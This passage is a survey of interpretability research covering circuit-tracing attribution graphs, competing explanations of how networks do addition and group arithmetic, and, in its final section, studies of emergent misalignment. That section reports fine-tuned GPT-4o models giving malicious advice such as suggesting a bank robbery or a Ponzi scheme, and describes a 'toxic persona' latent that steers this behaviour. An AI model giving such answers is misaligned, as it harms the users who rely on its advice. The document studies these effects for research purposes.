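The benchmarks of early 2025 tested latents one at a time, as detectors or as a means of steering. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing how multiple latents act together to produce one output. By August several groups had rebuilt it on open models, and their graphs looked much like Anthropic's. For addition, however, the method gives a different picture from the one other researchers had reached by studying the geometry of number representations.

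### From transcoder to attribution graph

An SAE rebuilds an activation vector from itself, so it can show what a model represents at some point but not how the model computed it. A transcoder instead takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, again through a few active latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the latents there are

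a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

and the predicted MLP output is

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where the E and D are matrices that training sets. JumpReLU turns values below a threshold into zero and leaves the others alone. The loss has the same two parts as an SAE's.

Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to many layers, which shortens the chains that a researcher has to follow. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" latents, each activating the next. The CLT collapsed this chain into latents in the first layer. If the model itself builds up the concept layer by layer, the CLT hides that process.

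Swapping every MLP for the CLT's predictions gives a replacement model. Anthropic's largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, and the replacement model's top next token matched the original's about half the time. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or that were very easy to predict. That is too unreliable for explaining a particular answer, so Anthropic also builds a local replacement model for each prompt. It adds back the CLT's error at each layer and holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. These changes guarantee that the local model's output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

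With those parts fixed, each latent's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and an attribution graph displays these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the likely output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the CLT failed to predict. An error node has no incoming edges, so tracing back stops there. The edge from latent s to latent t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) w(s→t)

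where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the effect on t of one unit of s, over all the direct routes between them.

A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The algorithm takes absolute values and rescales the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is then the product of its edges. Suppose half of the input to a "say Austin" latent comes from a "Texas" latent, and 40% of the input to "Texas" comes from "Dallas". The path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If N is the matrix of rescaled weights, the total influence of each node on every other is

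B = N + N² + N³ + …

with one term for each path length. By default the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which removes roughly nine in ten. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary, and a team's other choices can also change the circuit it reports. Researchers then sort the surviving latents by hand into groups with similar roles, called supernodes.

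Because the graph describes the local replacement model, researchers have to test it on the original model. For example, they might set a group of latents to the negative of its usual value and check whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of latents, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of an ablation, although predictions became much worse many layers downstream. Some of the agreement is automatic because the procedure fixes how latents respond within the layers that researchers edit, so a change in the model's output is better evidence.

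### Who rebuilt what

The joint account appeared in August 2025. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, describe work at five organisations.

| Organisation | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The original method; the Circuit Tracer library, by participants in its fellowship programme |
| EleutherAI | A separate graph library, Attribute; code for training CLTs on few graphics cards |
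| Goodfire | Its own internal implementation, used on GPT-2 small |
| Google DeepMind | Per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2, from Gemma Scope; efficient code for training CLTs |
| Decode | Neuronpedia's web interface for making graphs and testing them |

Circuit Tracer first supported Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and later Qwen3-4B. It began with per-layer transcoders and then added cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), Johnny Lin of Decode reports that four teams divided the work of training and comparing eleven transcoder designs.

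Those comparisons mostly agreed with Anthropic's. The teams used the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that a graph traces to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. On GPT-2, CLTs scored higher, though not dramatically, than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of parameters. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. A closer match to the original model's output did not guarantee a better graph. Fine-tuning one set of GPT-2 transcoders for a closer match reduced the divergence between the replacement model's output and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

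Anthropic had found that CLTs trained on unshuffled text were significantly worse, but the joint authors found that shuffling made training more stable and hardly affected the final result. They suspect that large batches make shuffling less important.

The graphs also showed mechanisms in small models that the Anthropic papers had not described. Llama 3.2 1B has latents that mark the ends of clauses, and it uses them to interpret ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may be the object of "changed" or the subject of a new clause. Altering these latents changed how the model continued the sentence. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models seem to combine latents for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with others for the rhyme itself. The researchers can't tell whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split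 one rule into pieces.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes.

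Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents but left the "say a capital" latents mostly unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. The team then suppressed the "Texas" latents and switched on California latents it had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

On Gemma-2-2B, the joint authors used the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The graph again showed "Texas" latents leading to latents that promote "Austin", and shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin. Lin demonstrated the interventions in Neuronpedia with a slightly reworded prompt. When he suppressed the "capital" latents, the model answered "Texas". When he suppressed the "Texas" latents, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York, and when he added a California latent, it answered "Sacramento".

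This is a good replication of the claim that a model can use the intermediate step. Gemma is a different model from a different company, and changing the state changed the capital in the same way. It is still unclear how much of the answer normally comes through Texas and how much through the shortcut. Negative steering pushes the "Texas" latents past zero, so it can suppress "Austin" even if the shortcut would have produced it by itself. Setting the latents to exactly zero would be a fairer comparison, although any part of "Texas" that the transcoder missed would remain and make the shortcut look stronger than it is.

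The Dallas prompt is also one on which the method works well. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The joint account gives no such rate for the open models, but mentions that error nodes often block the paths of most interest.

### Greater-than in GPT-2

Nobody knew beforehand how a model answers the Dallas prompt, but in 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien partly worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be above 11. They found MLP neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests whether a CLT leads to the same account.

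Goodfire trained its CLT on 100 million tokens of web text, with 49,152 latents in each of GPT-2's 12 layers. About 79 latents were active per token. The team made one graph, for the 1711 prompt, and selected the 16 latents that contributed most to each of the ten most likely answers. It then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and calculated how much each latent raised or lowered the score of every possible answer. The table lists some of the latents the team examined by hand.

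| Latent | Starting years that activate it | Answers it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low numbers |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even numbers |

Latent 399423, the parity latent, ranked sixth of 146 for the answer "20". It doesn't help with the task, because an even year after 1711 is no more correct than an odd one. In ordinary text it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, for example on "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire thinks it may represent opposition in general, with odd and even as one case. Another latent promoted multiples of 5, which doesn't help either.

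Some latents resemble the 2023 neurons in favouring larger years. But the neurons adjust to the starting year, and several of the most influential latents hardly adjust at all. For example, latent 425104 promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. Other latents cover such a narrow range of starting years that they look like entries in a lookup table. Together the latents could still produce correct answers, since the narrow ones can handle the cases that the broad ones get wrong.

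Both teams studied GPT-2 small, so the model can't explain the difference, but the way they selected components might. Hanna's team combined statistics from many prompts, while Goodfire chose latents from one graph, which favours those that happen to fire for 11. The sparsity penalty may also encourage narrow latents. A third possible cause is the measure of each component's effect on the answer. Researchers developed it for neurons, which write to the residual stream once, whereas a CLT latent writes at many layers. Goodfire found signs that the measure is unreliable for these latents. By this measure, latent 349410 responds only to the year 11, but in ordinary text it fires before many different numbers under 30.

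The two methods therefore lead to the same broad observation, that parts of GPT-2's MLPs favour later years, but not yet to the same explanation. Goodfire's evidence for the roles of its latents also consists of attributions and example texts, so a useful next step would be to test those roles by intervening on the latents.

### A helix or a lookup table

For addition, the two accounts differ more sharply. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that these models represent a number a roughly as a linear function of

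a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

which has nine terms. For each T, the cosine and sine place the number on a circle that it goes round once every T steps. The first term stretches the circle into a helix.

On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. With T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees and only the last digit matters, so the number 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 sits at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180, which stands for a last digit of 5. The circle with T = 100 gives the whole answer, 95, in the same way, but neighbouring numbers are much closer together on it. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models rotate the helices for a and b into one for a + b and read the answer from it.

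Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation for that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for an approximation from nine PCA components. Removing the helix hurt performance about as much as removing the whole activation. In GPT-J, MLPs 14 to 18 seem to build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 seem to turn it into an answer. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, though they suspect it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

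Ameisen and colleagues traced 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku and saw no rotation. One path in the graph handles the last digit. It goes through a latent that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, then to latents for sums ending in 5. A second path combines the rough sizes of the numbers into a sum of about 92. Together the two paths give 95. When the team suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, so only the last digit changed.

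The "6 and 9" latent is a lookup-table entry, and the design of the transcoder partly explains why it exists. Let f(x, y) be a latent's input before the threshold. If the two numbers contribute to it separately, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A latent for "the sum is 5" should be active for both pairs on the left and for neither on the right. That is impossible, because if both values on the left are above zero, at least one on the right must be too. Some intermediate latents therefore have to respond to particular combinations first. The same constraint applies to the model's own neurons, so lookup entries could be real. They appear at the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate.

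The joint authors think transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. The training loss rewards a transcoder for preserving information, but not shape. Ten latents, one for each last digit, can reproduce ten points on a circle perfectly, but a list of these latents doesn't show that 6 lies between 5 and 7. A graph also covers only one prompt. It can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but finding a rule for x + y requires comparing many sums, which is how Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix.

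Anthropic's team had earlier called the two accounts complementary. Some of its latents respond to the same pairs of numbers as neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark described in terms of waves. Others, such as a latent for sums that begin with 9, don't fit that description. Research that didn't use transcoders also supports the lookup account. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had found a "bag of heuristics" in the neurons of the same three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark used.

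So the helix describes how the models store numbers better than how they combine them, while the lookup latents describe how they combine numbers better than how they store them. The two sets of experiments also used different models. A direct comparison would train a CLT on GPT-J or Llama-3.1-8B, rotate a number's position on one of the circles, and check whether the right lookup latents activate. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT on Gemma-2-9B, a model of similar size, takes about 3,800 hours on one high-end graphics card, which is expensive for a small team but possible.

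### What the teams shared

Four of the joint account's 18 authors, Lindsey, Ameisen, Joshua Batson and Callum McDougall, had also co-written *Circuit Tracing*, and three others had commented on a draft. According to Lin, Anthropic staff spent considerable time helping other organisations implement the method correctly. Circuit Tracer came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, and its graphs for Gemma at first used transcoders released by Google, so people who used the tool on Gemma started with the same latents. Many of them also viewed their graphs on the same website.

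Goodfire worked the most independently. It trained its own cross-layer transcoder and wrote its own code for building and pruning graphs, taking only the display software from Anthropic. EleutherAI also wrote its library separately, but the joint account attributes no particular circuit to it.

The rebuilds show that the method doesn't depend on Anthropic's code or closed models. They are weaker evidence that the graphs break a computation into the same steps as the model, because every team used a similar sparsity objective and the same rule for drawing edges. For example, Anthropic's addition graph and Goodfire's greater-than graph both contain narrow, table-like latents. These may reflect how language models handle numbers, or they may be an artefact of training transcoders to be sparse. The evidence from neuron-level studies is mixed. Nikankin's team found heuristics in addition, but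 the greater-than neurons in Hanna's study were broader than Goodfire's latents.

### Later work

Most later papers extend the method to new material. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) applies CLTs to how models represent several languages. Its acknowledgements thank Hanna for advice on training CLTs and EleutherAI for computing time, so the group of people involved remained fairly small. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders trained for the purpose to produce graphs for Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images as well as text. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Each of its graphs explains one latent at one position and one step, not a whole image.

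Other work addresses problems that the 2025 papers raised. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group latents into supernodes with less manual labour. It also cites a 2026 study by Hanna and Ameisen of whether models plan their rhymes. They require a planning latent to represent the word before the model writes it and to affect whether the model writes it. Such criteria make it easier for another team to test a disputed circuit. The joint authors had asked what graphs would show if they explained a linear probe's reading instead of an output token, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) takes up this idea. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is another library for training CLTs and building graphs. It should make it easier to replicate a result without the original team's transcoders, which matters because these circuits are only as good as the latents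 they consist of, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

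## Rival explanations of networks trained on group arithmetic

The disagreement about how language models add is hard to settle, partly because nobody can test an explanation on everything such a model does. When a network learns only a single small arithmetic table, researchers can test it on every possible input, and mathematicians already understand the task. Even so, teams that studied the same kind of network have described different algorithms, despite agreeing on nearly every measurement.

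### Adding on a clock face

In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and learned to answer the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

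According to the team, the network adds angles on several circles, as in the helix account of addition in language models. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network combines the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

and then gives each candidate answer c the score

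cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which is highest when c is the right answer. Finally, it adds up the scores from all the circles.

The sum 8 + 6 modulo 12 shows why the network needs more than one circle. With k = 1, each step is 30 degrees, and the angles for 8 and 6 (240 and 180 degrees) add up to the position of 2, the correct answer. But the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score almost as well. On a second circle with k = 5, each step is 150 degrees, so 1 and 3 are far from 2.

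| Candidate answer | 2 | 1 or 3 | 0 or 4 | 11 or 5 | 10 or 6 | 9 or 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score with k = 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The right answer now scores 1 higher than the best wrong answer, instead of 0.13 higher. With 113 numbers, the best wrong answer on any single circle scores about 0.998, so the extra circles matter even more.

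The evidence for this account is strong. The network relied on five frequencies, and a weighted sum of five cosines of this form explained 95% of the variance in its output scores. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency.

### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this algorithm the clock. It reports that networks with a similar structure often use a different algorithm, called the pizza.

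A pizza network adds the two points on the circle as vectors instead of adding their angles. The resulting vector points halfway between the two inputs. For 8 + 6, with points at 240 and 180 degrees, it points to 210 degrees. For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, it points to 30 degrees, exactly the opposite way. The network therefore has to give opposite directions the same answer. It also has to cope with vectors of different lengths, because two points that are far apart partly cancel. The score for a candidate c becomes

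|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

Researchers can use the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart by holding the sum fixed, varying the difference between a and b, and watching the score of the right answer. For example, 7 + 7 and 10 + 4 both equal 2 modulo 12. With k = 1, a clock network gives the answer 2 the same score for both sums, while a pizza network gives it the full score for 7 + 7 and zero for 10 + 4, because 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the circle and cancel. With 113 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, and a pair that nearly cancels at one frequency usually doesn't at another, so a pizza network can still get every sum right by using circles at several frequencies.

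Both kinds of network arrange the number embeddings in circles, so the embeddings alone wouldn't show which algorithm a network uses. Zhong and colleagues also found that networks switch sharply between the two algorithms as network width or attention strength changes, and that many run several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel. Two teams with slightly different settings could therefore report different algorithms and both be right about their own networks.

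### Groups, representations and cosets

The next dispute was about networks of exactly the same design. Following it requires three ideas from algebra.

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the set. One member, the identity, changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. How one brackets a longer combination doesn't affect the result. The hours of a clock form a group under addition. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards also form a group, called S₅, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In S₅, unlike in clock addition, the order can change the result.

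A representation assigns a matrix to every member of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. For the clock, the matrices can be rotations. For S₅, each rearrangement can have a 5 × 5 matrix with a 1 in row j and column i if the rearrangement moves the card in place i to place j, and zeros elsewhere. Representations split into irreducible ones, which can't be split further. The 5 × 5 matrices split into a trivial part, which is the same for every rearrangement, and a four-dimensional part, the standard representation. Another irreducible representation, the sign, is +1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number.

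A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 rearrangements that leave the card in place 5 where it is. Combining each of its members with the same rearrangement gives a coset. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move the card in place 1 to place 5 form one coset. The subgroup's cosets divide the whole group into blocks of equal size, here five blocks of 24.

The networks had to complete the group's combination table. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which reuses the set-up, trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and tests on the other 8,640. The test pairs are new combinations of familiar rearrangements, so a network can't answer them from memory.

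### Two accounts of the same network

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the clock account to any finite group. They proposed that a network with one hidden layer looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of the matrix for abc⁻¹. The trace is highest for the identity, so c = ab scores highest. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the clock's score.

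In their main S₅ network, the sign and standard representations explained nearly all the variance in the embeddings and 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Of the 128 neurons, 7 belonged to the sign representation, 119 belonged to the standard representation, and 2 never fired. The team could recover the matrices for the product ab from the hidden layer almost exactly. Removing the directions that carry the standard matrix for ab raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing at random (4.79). Removing the directions that carry only a or only b made no difference.

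In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design on S₅ and another 100 on S₆, the rearrangements of six cards. They noticed that a neuron's input from each rearrangement took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of some subgroup. Over 99.2% of the neurons showed this pattern to some degree, and for most of them the match was almost perfect.

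Their account works through yes-or-no questions such as "does the product move the card in place 1 to place 5?" If b acts first and moves that card to place i, and a moves the card in place j to place 5, the answer is yes exactly when i = j. For example, suppose the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and a neuron receives the value of j from a and minus the value of i from b. If i = j = 2, the inputs 2 and −2 cancel. If i = 2 and j = 1, the total is 4 − 2 = 2 and the neuron fires, which shows that the answer is no. If i = 2 and j = 4, the answer is also no, but the total is −4, which the ReLU turns into zero. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires in that case. S₅ has 25 such questions, and their answers together uniquely identify the product.

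The team then deleted the neurons that didn't follow cosets, and accuracy didn't change in 126 of the 128 networks. It also made changes whose effects the coset account predicts. Flipping the sign of one input should stop the cancellation, and accuracy fell to 0% when the team did this. Flipping both signs should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron compute what otherwise takes two, reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

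Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fits their account just as well. The 25 answers, written in a 5 × 5 grid with 1 for yes and 0 for no, form the product's permutation matrix, so reading that matrix from the hidden layer doesn't show that the network multiplied two matrices to get it. The output scores also fit both accounts. The trace for the standard representation is the number of cards that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. The number of such cards equals the number of cosets from the 25 questions that contain both ab and c.

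The ablations were convincing for the same reason. A function that is constant on these cosets consists of a standard part and a constant. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the standard part for the product, they also removed the answers to the 25 questions. The teams had identified the same information in the same neurons and shown that the network needs it. They disagreed about one measurement. Stander's team found no sign that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. But most of the dispute was about how the network gets from a and b to their product.

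The teams were fairly independent. Nanda and Chan co-wrote both the paper on the rotation account and the paper on the representation account, so those two are closely connected. The paper by Stander's team shares no authors with them, though the team discussed the project with Chughtai.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) compared the accounts more strictly in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. (The Wu of AxBench is a different researcher.) They first repeated Stander's interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so the coset account cannot be true of these networks.

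| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Flip the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

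Every change had the same kind of effect as on S₅. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them supported it only weakly, because networks that work differently also pass them.

The team also pointed out gaps in both accounts. Chughtai claimed that ReLU neurons multiply matrices but didn't explain how. Stander described when a neuron's inputs cancel, but many sets of values would fit that description, and some would also bring the total close to zero when the inputs shouldn't cancel. Stander also said little about how the output layer weights the neurons and didn't mention the output bias, which is large in practice. Someone who knew only that a network fitted one of these descriptions couldn't be sure that it gives the right answers.

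Wu and colleagues proposed an account that fills in these steps. The standard representation of S₅ moves a set of five evenly spaced vectors among themselves, just as the rearrangements move the five cards. Each neuron's weights come from a pair of these vectors, with one neuron, or a few that act as one, for each of the 25 pairs. Apart from a constant and an overall scale, the neurons together give a candidate c the score

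−(max(0, v(p(1)) − v(1)) + … + max(0, v(p(5)) − v(5)))

where v(1) to v(5) are numbers set by the weights and p is the rearrangement a⁻¹cb⁻¹. If c is the right answer, p leaves every card in place and the score is 0. For any other candidate, p moves some cards, and if the five numbers are all different, at least one term is positive and the score is negative. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 from the earlier example, a candidate whose p swaps places 1 and 2 scores −2.

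To test an account, the team turned it into a compact proof, a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy and takes less time than running the network on every input. A program called a verifier uses the weights and the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It works out how far the right answer leads in the idealised network and how much the real network could reduce that lead. If the right answer leads by 4 and the differences between the networks can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be correct on that input. If they could reduce it by 5, the proof fails for that input, even though the network may still be right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs for which the proof succeeds. A false explanation can't raise the guaranteed accuracy above the true accuracy, because the verifier checks everything against the actual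 weights.

A good explanation also makes verification faster. Because the score above depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, the idealised network's lead is the same for every pair of inputs, and the verifier needs to check only one pair.

Proofs based on the combined account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅. The average guarantee across all 100 was 50.4%, because most of the other networks had guarantees near zero. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, not counting the time to find the vectors in each network, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network they were tried on, including some the team trained without an output bias to make the proof easier. The team reports no useful guarantee from the representation account either.

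The low guarantees were informative, because the researchers inspected the weights and found that 45% of the networks didn't fit their account. For example, some of the 25 pairs were missing, or different neurons used different values of v. The average guarantee among the remaining networks was 91.7%. All 100 networks had neurons that followed both a single representation and the cosets of a subgroup, so both earlier teams had described the neurons correctly. These two properties together are equivalent to the new description of one neuron's input weights, but they don't cover how the neurons fit together.

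The combined account also explains why S₅ networks learn the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one, which Chughtai's team had observed but couldn't explain. The smallest suitable set of vectors has 5 members for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Across all the representations of S₅, the smaller this set is, the more often networks learn the representation. This is good independent support, because nobody had designed the account to fit those frequencies.

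Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, because whoever translates an informal explanation into a verifier might do so too cautiously. Here, Wu's team did the translation and was also proposing the rival account. The combined account didn't fit 78% of the networks trained on A₅, the group of even rearrangements of five cards. For modular addition, whose representations involve complex numbers, the team only speculates that something similar happens.

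### One algorithm behind the variants

Some disagreements about these networks depend on which mathematical transform researchers use to analyze them. Work on multiplication modulo a prime had suggested that networks need every frequency at once, and so use a less interpretable method than they do for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to a Fourier transform designed for addition. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Under a Fourier transform over these exponents, the embeddings use only a few frequencies, as they do for addition. Repeating the original measurement would not have revealed this.

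*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found the periodic features and trigonometric identities of the Fourier account in a very different architecture, a diffusion model that does modular addition with images.

McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, go further and argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, for example, a number from 0 to 14 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5, so if the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 8. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by in this way, but a network can approximate the method. Modulo 59, the response of a neuron with frequency 15 repeats about every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 steps, so if it responds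 strongly to a number, it also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below. These numbers nearly form a coset, and groups of neurons with different spacings together narrow down the answer.

The researchers found these approximate cosets in a pizza network that Zhong's team had released. After the researchers renumbered the inputs to a pizza neuron, the neuron looked the same as a simple neuron. A clock network showed the same approximate remainder scheme.

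If this is right, the test modulo 53 is less conclusive. The group has no exact cosets, but networks trained on it may use approximate ones. A looser version of the coset account might then explain why these networks respond to the interventions as S₅ networks do.

One objection to the unified account is that it can hide important differences. The clock and pizza algorithms respond differently to 7 + 7 and 10 + 4, and a description that covers both doesn't determine which response a network will give. Whether they count as the same algorithm depends on what someone wants to predict. Another concern is that neurons can look alike in plots but play different roles in the network. A compact proof based on the abstract algorithm would be a harder test, because it would show whether the description is detailed enough to guarantee correct answers.

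### What carries over to large models

Research on the group networks suggests that to settle a dispute, two teams need an experiment for which their explanations predict different results, such as holding a sum fixed while varying the difference. It isn't enough for each team to show that its own components matter. The teams also need to run their tests on a network where one of the explanations can't be true, and each explanation has to be complete enough for someone else to calculate the network's output from it.

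Compact proofs are hard to extend to language models. They require a precise definition of the right answer for every input, and the verifier checked the real S₅ networks against all 14,400 input pairs. Stander and colleagues had to do a lot of work to understand a network with one hidden layer, although they had the full set of inputs and well-developed mathematics for the task.

The other kinds of test are easier to transfer. For addition in language models, researchers could compare sums such as 36 + 59 and 35 + 60, which have the same total but add numbers with different last digits. Damaging a lookup entry for "6 and 9" should affect only the first sum, while interfering with a rotation that both sums share should affect both.

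## Three groups find a direction behind emergent misalignment

In June and July 2025, three teams published explanations of emergent misalignment in large language models. Each reported a direction in activation space that makes a model behave badly when added and better when removed. The teams used different methods and models, so they may not have found the same thing.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

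In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the team called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

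Betley's team also ran a control in which the user asks for the same insecure code for a security course. Fine-tuning on this version produced much less misalignment, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect.

Researchers measure misalignment by asking a model open-ended questions and having another language model grade the answers. The share of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley's team found that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48.

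### Three ways to find a direction

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health and law, and every dataset caused misalignment. (This is not the Wang of the Mamba comparison.) They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, which had no chat training. They then ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had increased.

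The team steered with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. They call the most effective one, number 10 in the ranking, the "toxic persona" latent. When they added its direction to the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment, almost completely in those fine-tuned on insecure code but less so in those fine-tuned on bad legal advice. The change in the latent's activity also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

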